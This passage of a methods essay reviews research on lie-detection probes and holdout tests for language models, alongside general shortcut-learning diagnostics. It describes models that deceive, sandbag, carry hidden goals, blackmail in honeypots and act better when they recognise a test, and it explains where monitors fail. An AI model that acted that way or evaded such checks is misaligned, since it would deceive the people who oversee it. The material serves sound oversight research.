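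Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a widely used recipe. It starts with a plain statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", which the researcher feeds to the model twice as if it were the model's own reply. The first time, the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person. The second time, it tells the model to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researcher records the activations at one layer for each token of the reply, drops the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn whether the fact came out true, and averages the rest into a vector *h*. Logistic regression then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

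$$P(\text{dishonest}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 after the deceptive prompt and close to 0 after the honest one.

Both replies use the same words, so length and style can't distinguish them. They differ only in the instruction, which also determines the label. Other ways of generating the data introduce other cues. If the model writes its own honest and dishonest replies, the instruction may also change their tone and length. If the researcher gives the model a character with a motive to lie, the role-play framing may correlate with lying.

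### Lies told in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny established facts. They used 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, with about 100 yes-or-no questions each. Three models answered every question twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses.

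In this first version, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe that only detected which prompt was used would score perfectly. Von Klinski and colleagues removed that cue by placing both true and false answers after the same character prompt.

They also built three tests in which a suspected cue is misleading. In one, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more likely. In another, the system prompt describes a person who privately believes the falsehood. In the third, the false answer follows a formatting instruction, such as using square brackets, and the true answer breaks it. The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

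| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood reversed | Belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
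| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
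| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe, with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

(The second row is von Klinski and colleagues' own adaptation of the first.)

The probe that reads the reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328 once both answers shared a prompt, so it usually ranked them the wrong way round. A simple model shows how that can happen. Let *t* be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let *c* be +1 if the answer complies with what the model was told to do and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the activations contain a trace of each, along perpendicular directions *u* and *v*:

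$$h = t\,u + c\,v + \text{noise}$$

If true answers always comply in the training data, then *t* = *c*. With equal noise in every direction, the probe learns the combined direction *w* = *u* + *v*. On new answers, its average score is

$$w^{\top}h = t\,\lVert u\rVert^2 + c\,\lVert v\rVert^2$$

When true answers break the instruction, *c* = −*t* and the score becomes $t\,(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2)$. If the activations encode compliance more strongly than truth, so that $\lVert v\rVert > \lVert u\rVert$, the probe scores true answers lower than false ones.

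The new probe's training data break the link between *t* and *c*. They include ordinary statements and questions where the system prompt calls for the wrong answer, but the probe must still label answers by whether they are true. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data with those cues in mind. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence that it works in new scenarios, because its training facts concerned only cities, Spanish translations and chemical symbols. It scored at least 0.900 on the characters in all three models.

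Compliance can't be the whole explanation. Two of the earlier probes scored 0.105 and 0.032 when compliance was reversed, but 0.885 and 0.901 on the characters with a shared prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three cue tests but scored 0.171 on the characters. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that other cues have yet to be found.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model is lying when it says something false while playing a character. von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because it could mislead a user whether or not the model is playing a role. Natarajan and colleagues count it as a mistake when a probe flags fiction. A developer has to choose a definition before labelling any examples, because flagging a character's false statement can be correct under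 the first definition but is a false positive under the second.

### The instruction or the lie?

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked four Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions, with one system prompt requesting honest answers and another requesting false ones. Probes separated the two sets with an AUC of at least 0.998, even though the model may not have lied in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, where it appeared to give the correct answer despite the instruction.

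The probe did equally well on these. With the largest model, its AUC was 1.000 where the model had demonstrably lied and 0.998 where it had not. The probe was therefore detecting that the model had been told to lie. Kumar notes that this could still be useful for monitoring if the probe reads an intention to deceive. But the probe could also be reading only a trace of the prompt.

Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, including pirate and robot. The probe for the 27-billion-parameter model fell to an average AUC of 0.485, no better than guessing. Retraining with four of the styles added raised the average on the other four to 0.983, but the two figures come from different layers of the model. The table separates the effect of the layer from that of the added styles.

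| Style absent from training | Layer 27, plain training | Layer 34, plain training | Layer 34, four styles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

At the same layer, the added styles raised the average by 0.062. Most of the recovery coincided with the change of layer. Kumar selected layer 34 during the training with added styles, so a developer with only plain answers might not have chosen it. The added styles did help on unseen styles, especially sarcasm, but by far less than the full rise from 0.485 to 0.983.

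The unseen styles also kept the same contrast between honest and dishonest instructions, so a probe's score would have improved just as much from detecting the instruction more reliably as from detecting lying more reliably.

The probes had more trouble when the kind of deception changed. On the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.147 and one trained on role-play scored 0.222 on examples from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. Choosing a better layer for the new data did not close such gaps on average.

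### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether a better-worded instruction could produce a probe for every kind of deception. They used Gemma 2 9B and ten datasets, ranging from plain instructed lies to sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The ordinary instruction-pair probe, which was not trained on any of them, averaged 0.689.

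| Probe | Mean AUC on ten datasets | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction pair | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best matched probe for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 |

Natarajan and colleagues selected the best single probe using 150 examples from three of the ten datasets, which gave it a slight advantage even though they kept those examples out of the final test. The matched probes had a much larger advantage. The researchers wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, then reported whichever probe did best on each dataset's test data. Some of the 0.108 is therefore luck, since the highest of 16 noisy scores tends to be too high.

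To check how much, they split each dataset in half, chose a probe on one half and tested all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception, and the probe written for that kind beat the ordinary probe in 12 of 16 cases. Matching the probe to the kind of deception therefore helps, but it requires knowing which kind to expect. Even when they chose probes using the test data, the average score was still about 0.2 below the in-distribution scores.

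In one of their examples, compliance misled a probe. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson, told to protect the company's reputation, truthfully answered a question about known software faults in the 737 MAX. The ordinary probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies did not.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The wording of the system prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. Collecting more facts would therefore improve this kind of probe very little.

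### Wrong answers instead of lies

The results in *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) look better, partly because the task is different. The paper uses activations from a middle layer of a model to predict whether the model will answer a factual question correctly. It describes the aim as a kind of lie detector, but a model that lies usually knows the right answer, so a signal of ignorance may be absent when the model deceives someone.

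They trained the detector on one of four question sets and tested it on each of the others, using the same layer throughout. Most AUCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector was given only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it was also given the answer. In-distribution AUCs for the same model, Qwen-2.5-7B, were 0.82 to 0.87 with only the question and 0.87 to 0.94 with the answer as well, though the layer was chosen separately for each dataset. Transfer between these question sets was much better than Kumar found between kinds of deception.

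Three of the four datasets contain short open questions on general knowledge, and the fourth is a multiple-choice exam. The held-out datasets therefore draw questions from new sources but test a familiar task. A detector could also do fairly well on them by recognising obscure questions, without measuring the model's internal uncertainty.

Bhatnagar and colleagues also trained on all four datasets together and reported strong results on each, which they present as evidence that the learned features don't depend on the dataset. But those scores are in-distribution, because the training data included every dataset they tested on. Only the results from training on one dataset and testing on another measure transfer.

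### What 28 families of falsehood can teach

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem through the training data. Its dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, each with its own topic or format. The dataset has equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts, and it controls for their length and number of messages.

About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". Both the first answer and the reply to the follow-up can be honest or deceptive, and all four combinations occur, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that something false appeared earlier. The researchers also mixed text that a model wrote itself with text inserted on its behalf, so that a probe couldn't use this difference to infer the label.

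The paper's most flexible probe, a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens at once, had an AUC of 0.998 on validation examples. This is an in-distribution score because the examples came from the same 28 families as the training data, although they shared no source prompts with it. The real holdouts are separate settings in which an AI agent uses tools to do a job. In half of the episodes of one setting, SHADE-Arena, the agent also has instructions to carry out a hidden side task, and the probe must flag the steps after that task begins.

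The best probes scored 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on a second setting, BashArena. The best language models that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. At a 1% false positive rate on the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than Kimi K3, one of those language models. These results are strong evidence that the probes transfer from mostly artificial conversations to long agent sessions on tasks that were not in the training data.

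Three features of the test favour the probes. First, the agent has read the instruction to pursue the side task, so its activations may carry a trace of it, while the models that monitor its actions don't see its system prompt. This advantage is limited because the steps before the side task begins count as negatives, even though the agent has already read the instruction. But the trace could still help a probe tell these episodes from honest ones, which contain no such instruction. Second, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure false positives. Third, on BashArena they asked the agent whether it had acted "towards a hidden side task", because a more general question gave too many false alarms. The specific question raised the AUC of most probes by 0.03 to 0.12, but people using a monitor in practice can't always know what to ask.

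Training on more transcripts kept improving the SHADE-Arena results up to the full collection, even though the 28 families stayed the same. By contrast, detectors of AI-written text transferred worse after training on a much larger dataset than on a small one. The variety of situations within each FIBS family may have helped.

Other tests used eight models, seven of them from earlier research, with a hidden goal that they had learned to deny. The transcript alone can't show whether a denial is a lie, because the same words may be true of one model and false of another. The probe's AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This did about as well as the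 probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.908.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models themselves, with a goal that depended on the customer. When the system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer, the model steered them towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. It behaved normally for free users. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, so an auditor who tested only the free version would have missed the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users, the model may in some sense believe the denial.

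### When safety training is the thing tested

Developers can also use a holdout to test a model's behaviour, by training it to act safely in some scenarios and measuring how often it misbehaves in others. A model that rarely misbehaves in familiar scenarios may have learned the principle the developers wanted to teach, or only a narrower habit tied to those scenarios.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training close to a test with training far from it. The test consists of three honeypots, fictional scenarios that give a model the chance to do harm, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that declined the harmful option. They also built a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma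 and asks the model for advice.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Harmful behaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, safe responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, responses that explain the ethics | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, rewritten to fit Anthropic's principles | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
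| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

Training on 85 million tokens of similar scenarios and training on 3 million tokens of advice worked equally well on the honeypots. In a broader automated audit that covered other kinds of misbehaviour, training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best of those compared. A developer who looked only at the honeypots would have seen no reason to prefer the advice-trained model, just as one who tested only on a random split would have missed Model B's weakness.

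Training on data unlike the test scenarios was not enough by itself. Without the final rewriting, the advice data left harmful behaviour at 19%, slightly worse than the plainest version of the similar scenarios. In both datasets, the quality of the responses accounted for most of the difference on the honeypots, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance from the test. Anthropic also ran both the training and the audit on its own models.

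Anthropic's released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But it misbehaved in situations far from that training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on those scenarios. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. It also acknowledges that the company's audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

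Kutasov and colleagues traced the original problem to Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of the conversations Anthropic used for it had no tools, but the honeypots gave the model tools to use. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations helped, even though the model never needed the tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from other researchers, who found that standard safety training fixed a misaligned model's behaviour in chat but not in agent tasks.

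A model's behaviour can even depend on the name a scenario gives the AI. In one honeypot about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was called "Claude" than when it had another name. Part of the safe behaviour was apparently tied to the character described in training.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that a standard test can miss harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain cue. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on bad security advice presented as teaching material. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions followed a remark about preparing a security class. Models trained on their own outputs, rather than on text from elsewhere, showed no misalignment in either condition.

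*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that safety training still reduced profitable rule-breaking when the people, documents and tools in a scenario changed. The training also carried over to new wordings of what the model was allowed to do, and when the permission became wider, the model used it instead of refusing everything. However, the changed scenarios kept the same underlying rules about resources and permission, which is like testing a scam filter on the parcel-fee scam with a different courier and a different sum.

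Larger changes to the environment can reverse the result. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that larger, more capable models resisted harmful shortcuts in one training environment but exploited them more in another. The difference came from features such as the model's assigned role and hints that it could game the task. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would behave harmfully.

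### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a scam filter, a language model can behave differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming on a test.

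The held-out evaluations covered 26 kinds of test in more than 180 environments, chosen to differ from the training data. After training, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. The holdout was broad and the improvement very large compared with the other studies here. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers made the models more aware of being tested, they took fewer covert actions, and making them less aware had the opposite effect. The researchers concluded that this awareness might explain part of the improvement.

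A little algebra shows how large that part could be. Let *a* be the share of episodes in which the model recognises a test, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be its rates of covert action when it does and doesn't. The measured rate is

$$r = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $r_1$ is 2% and $r_0$ is 20%. If training raises the share of tests the model recognises from 40% to 95% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls from 12.8% to 2.9%. In real use, where the model has no test to recognise, the rate would still be 20%.

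Recognition alone could explain o3's drop from 13% to 0.4% only if the model recognised at least 97% of the tests after training. This is because the original 13% is an average of the aware and unaware rates, and the unaware rate is higher, so $r_0$ was at least 13% before training. Training therefore probably reduced covert action in unrecognised episodes too, but the remaining rate could be well above 0.4%, and as high as 4% if the model recognised 90% of the tests. These calculations treat all the environments as equally tempting, which they surely weren't. Reading the model's reasoning gives only a rough estimate of *a*, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

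Recognising that a scenario is artificial may make a model behave worse rather than better. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude sometimes read the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and then acted as AIs do in fiction. Making a test more realistic could therefore raise or lower the measured rate of misbehaviour.

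## How can a shortcut be told from generalisation?

A model can do worse on a held-out scenario because it relied on a cue that the scenario lacks or reverses. But the scenario may also be harder for any model, or the right answers may depend on evidence that never appeared in the training data, so the model couldn't have learned to use it. The gap between in-distribution and held-out scores isn't enough to tell which cause is responsible, and the causes need different remedies.

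One more training run separates difficulty from the other two. Suppose the scam filter has an accuracy of 0.95 on a random split, but only 0.70 on job messages when the developers hold out the fake-job scheme. They then train a second filter on some of the job messages, test it on the rest, and get 0.88. Call the three scores $S_{\text{known}}$, $S_{\text{out}}$ and $S_{\text{within}}$. Then

$$S_{\text{known}} - S_{\text{out}} = (S_{\text{known}} - S_{\text{within}}) + (S_{\text{within}} - S_{\text{out}})$$

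or 0.25 = 0.07 + 0.18. Even a filter trained on job messages loses 0.07, so that part reflects difficulty. The other 0.18 is failed transfer. A model could have classified those messages correctly, but this one didn't learn how from the other schemes.

Both parts are estimates. The second filter usually has fewer messages to learn from, which makes the scenario look harder than it is. It may also learn a cue found only in job messages, which makes the scenario look easier. The 0.18 still combines the effects of shortcuts and missing evidence. If fake employers can be recognised because they ask applicants to pay for equipment, the filter could not have learned this from parcel-fee messages.

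*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a model's loss of performance into three terms. The first is an increase in examples that are hard but common in training. The second is a change in how the features relate to the outcome, as when a cue stops going with the right answer. The third is poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training. These terms match the simpler calculation only loosely, because an unfamiliar message that is also ambiguous would count towards the paper's third term but towards the 0.07 here.

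*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) reports enough scores to do the simpler calculation on real data. Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on one collection and tested it on another. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

| Trained on → tested on | Known | Within the new collection | Held out | Difficulty | Failed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
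| Urdu fake news: Notri-Fact → Ax-to-Grind | 0.954 | 0.929 | 0.771 | 0.025 | 0.158 |
| Sarcasm: forum posts → tweets | 0.788 | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.100 | 0.046 |

The two gaps are similar (0.183 and 0.146) but have different causes. Most of the sarcasm gap arises because irony in tweets is hard for the model to detect even after training on them. Some of that apparent difficulty may come from the smaller number of tweets (4,601, compared with 9,386 forum posts).

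### Hiding the evidence

A *partial-input baseline* is a model trained on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to determine the answer. If it does well anyway, the data contain a cue. For the scam filter, the developers might train a classifier only on the length and date of each message.

The test became well known through natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was 67.0% on the SNLI dataset and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets. Guessing would give about 33% on each. The researchers attributed the classifier's accuracy to habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses.

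Such cues can survive a change of source. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained hypothesis-only models on SNLI and tested them on examples written by GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.82 for a simple word-based model and from 0.72 to 0.88 for BERT, an older language model. A developer who held out GPT-4's examples as a new source would have seen no drop in accuracy, even though the models were never given the premise. Cues can also reverse on new data. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), a hypothesis-only model trained on MultiNLI had an AUC of 0.608 on one outside dataset and below 0.5, which is worse than chance, on another.

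Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, applied the same idea to a popular fake-news corpus. It combines 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier that saw only each article's subject label, such as "worldnews", had an F1 of 1.000, because the genuine and fake articles share no subject labels. Titles alone gave 0.927. A linear classifier trained on the full text of only 543 articles reached 0.933, which also suggests that the signal is shallow.

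A partial-input baseline shows that a cue is available, but not that the full model uses it. Fomin's dataset classifier had the same limitation. A tester can check the full model directly by giving it only the cue. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) did this with images, comparing a trained network's performance when given only the object with its performance when given only the cue. When the cue was a small patch added to the image, ResNet-18 relied mainly on the patch, regardless of how strongly the patch had correlated with the label in training. However, an image without its object is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's outputs for it may not reflect how it handles ordinary images.

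A near match between a baseline and the full model can also have two explanations, a very hard test or poor training data. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), whose examples are deliberately difficult, a full RoBERTa model scored 43.3% and 43.0% on the two hardest test sets, and a hypothesis-only version scored 42.6% and 41.5%. To find out which explanation was right, the researchers tested the full model on MultiNLI, where it scored about 86%, as good as a BERT model trained on almost six times as many examples from SNLI and MultiNLI. They concluded that the training data were fine and the test was hard.

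### Removing the cue

Another approach is to delete a suspected cue and see how far the score falls. With subject labels removed, Verma's F1 on titles and text was 0.9935. Also removing the agency's name, which appeared in 99.2% of genuine articles and 0.04% of fake ones, and duplicate articles, which a model could have memorised, lowered F1 only to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 most influential words as well lowered it to 0.926. The remaining cues included reporting conventions in genuine articles, such as "said" and the names of weekdays, and web conventions in fake ones, such as "video" and "featured image". A small drop after removing a cue therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, because other cues may carry the same information.

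In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) removed cues in two ways. They trained models to predict from short summaries of the facts whether claims at the UK Employment Tribunal had succeeded. The summaries came from judgments written after the decision, so their wording could reveal the outcome. A language model flagged 200 of the 5,000 three-word phrases in the classifier's vocabulary, such as "claimant failed to", as likely to reveal the outcome.

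| Phrases available to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 suspected giveaways | 56.07 |
| All in training, the 200 removed from the test | 60.85 |
| The 200 removed before training | 61.62 |

The second row shows that the suspected phrases are enough to predict many outcomes. The third shows that the trained classifier depends on them for only 1.4 points. The last shows that a classifier trained without them does almost as well. Watson and colleagues conclude that models take such shortcuts when they can but can also learn useful signals without them.

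That conclusion depends on a doubtful list of phrases. On a sample of 30 phrases, two legal experts agreed with each other 73% of the time, and the language model agreed with one of them 67% of the time and with the other 53%. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like the name of a type of claim, which a lawyer would know before the hearing. The 56.07 may therefore include legitimate evidence, and the 61.62 may include giveaways that the list missed. The differences are also small for a test of 1,128 claims, where an accuracy near 62% has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

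Some cues, such as length, can't be deleted, so the tester has to equalise them. In the Ax-to-Grind collection of Urdu news, fake articles average 117 words and genuine ones 35. Haroon cut every article to at most 50 words before training and testing, and F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. But the cap only reduces the length cue, since many genuine articles are shorter than 50 words. A better test would compare fake and genuine articles of the same length.

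Haroon's main evidence for a length shortcut comes from Notri-Fact, where fake and genuine articles both average 160 to 170 words. The model trained on Ax-to-Grind labelled 99.7% of these articles fake. The reported macro-F1 of 0.005 can't be right, because the accuracy was 0.501 and labelling every article fake would give a macro-F1 of about 0.33. The reported figure matches the F1 for the genuine class alone.

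A rule such as "long articles are fake" could explain why nearly everything was labelled fake. But the collections also differ in topic, with much more cricket and entertainment in Notri-Fact. Cutting the Notri-Fact articles to 35 words would help show whether length was the cue. If it was, many of the "fake" verdicts should change to "genuine".

The same explanation doesn't work for sarcasm. Haroon predicts that a model trained on tweets will fail on forum posts because the posts are longer. But ironic and ordinary tweets have almost the same average length, so the model had little reason to associate length with irony. The paper reports a collapse in this test, but it also reports that a technical error kept the test from being completed, so the result is unusable.

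### When the mix of classes changes as well

Since removing cues had so little effect, Verma also held out topics. Verma trained the detectors on genuine articles labelled "politicsNews" and fake articles from three subject groups, then tested them on genuine world news and fake articles from three other groups. The F1 of the best linear classifier fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. But the share of fake articles in the test set also fell, from 46% to 12%, which by itself lowers F1. After Verma resampled the test set to restore the original mix, F1 was 0.9427.

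Average precision depends on class proportions, since a random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of fake articles. Verma treats a 5.2-point fall in average precision as the real loss of skill, on the mistaken grounds that class proportions don't affect it. AUC doesn't depend on class proportions, and it fell by only 1.2 points, from 0.9995 to 0.9872, so the linear classifier kept most of its ability to rank articles when the topic changed.

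DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did better than the linear classifier on the random split, with an F1 of 0.9993, but far worse on the held-out topics, with 0.2592. It wrongly labelled about 77% of the genuine articles as fake. Restoring the original mix of fake and genuine articles raised its F1 to 0.689, little better than the 0.631 from calling everything fake. Its AUC was still 0.965, so much of the fall came from keeping the old threshold. The fall did not show up in validation, where F1 was 0.9995, because the validation articles came from the training topics.

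The published figures also show that nearly all the fall in accuracy on the held-out topics comes from failed transfer, not from those topics being harder. On the random split, DistilBERT made about five errors in 7,766 articles, roughly 2,200 of which came from the topics that Verma later held out. Even if all five errors were on those topics, accuracy on them was above 99% when they were in the training data, compared with about 32% when they were held out.

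Verma's explanation is that the stronger model learned the publishers' house styles more precisely. But the held-out genuine articles came from the same agency as the training ones, so the model could still have recognised that agency's style. It seems more likely that the model relied on topic, because every genuine article in training was about politics.

All three of Verma's models did barely better than chance on LIAR, a set of short political statements fact-checked by PolitiFact, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57. The difficulty of LIAR could explain much of this result, which weakens it as evidence of a shortcut. The statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, and may be hard to judge as true or false from their text alone. The score of a model trained on LIAR itself is needed to tell how much this difficulty contributed.

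### Setting the cue against the evidence

In a *cue-conflict* test, the cue points to one answer and the evidence to another, and the tester counts how often the model follows each. These counts are more informative than accuracy alone because a confused model and a model that follows the cue can both be wrong, but only the second gives the wrong answer that the cue suggests. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut feature by the model's performance on such examples.

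Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, tested six models that act as judges of recorded speech. Developers sometimes give these judges a written description of the recording, including a label from a separate classifier. Park and colleagues supplied a deliberately wrong label along with the audio. The table shows how accurately the judges named the emotion (eight options) and the language (four options).

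| Judge | Emotion, audio only | Emotion, audio and wrong label | Language, audio only | Language, transcript only | Language, audio and wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.47 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
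| Voxtral-Small-24B | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

(GPT-Audio doesn't accept text alone, so its transcript-only score comes from GPT-4o.)

Five of the six judges scored 0.10 or less when given a wrong emotion label, but four remained nearly perfect when given a wrong language label. Park and colleagues conclude that judges copy the label only when they can't get the answer from the audio. However, the written description also contains a transcript, which reveals the language without any audio. The clearest example is Voxtral, which could hardly ever name the language from audio alone, yet scored 0.72 with the audio, the transcript and a wrong label. The language test therefore shows that the judges used some evidence over the label, but not that this evidence was the audio.

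It is also debatable whether copying the emotion label is a mistake. The classifier that normally supplies the label is right 80% of the time, while the judges are right 13% to 68% of the time on their own, so deferring to the label would be sensible in ordinary use. A cue-conflict test measures how much a judge relies on the cue, but the tester still has to decide whether that reliance is justified. It isn't justified when developers use the judge to check the audio independently.

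The result can depend on where the tester places the cue. GPT-Audio repeated a wrong emotion label 45% of the time when the label came after the question and 99% of the time when it appeared as a hint in the scoring instructions. A test that used only one placement could make this judge look either moderately or almost completely dependent on the label.

Park and colleagues also asked the judges to choose the better of two clips, presenting each pair in both orders. When the two clips came in a single recording, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking always chose the same position in both orders, so it was right exactly half the time. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this shortcut from being unable to hear a difference, because a judge that guessed would also be right about half the time. But a guessing judge would choose the same position in both orders for only about half the pairs.

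Running such tests on robots is slow, so *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) examines a model's internal activations instead. It pairs the instruction for one task with the visual cue that accompanied another in training, then measures whether the model's representation of its next action more closely resembles the instruction or the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and camera viewpoint, this measurement correlated strongly with the paper's measure of shortcut reliance.

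### Changing one fact at a time

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes *contrast sets*, which are groups of nearly identical test examples. An expert changes an existing example slightly, usually in a way that alters the correct answer. For the parcel message, the expert might replace the stranger's payment page with the courier's real one but keep the odd sum and the urgent tone.

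A filter that relies on the tone will give the same verdict on both versions, so it will get exactly one of each pair right. Its accuracy is 50%, but it gets no pair completely right. Model A, with 80% accuracy and independent errors, would get both right in 64% of pairs. Contrast sets take expert time to write, and they reveal a shortcut only if the expert leaves the relevant cue unchanged. Verma's corpus has no natural pairs of this kind, because no publisher in it has both true and false articles.

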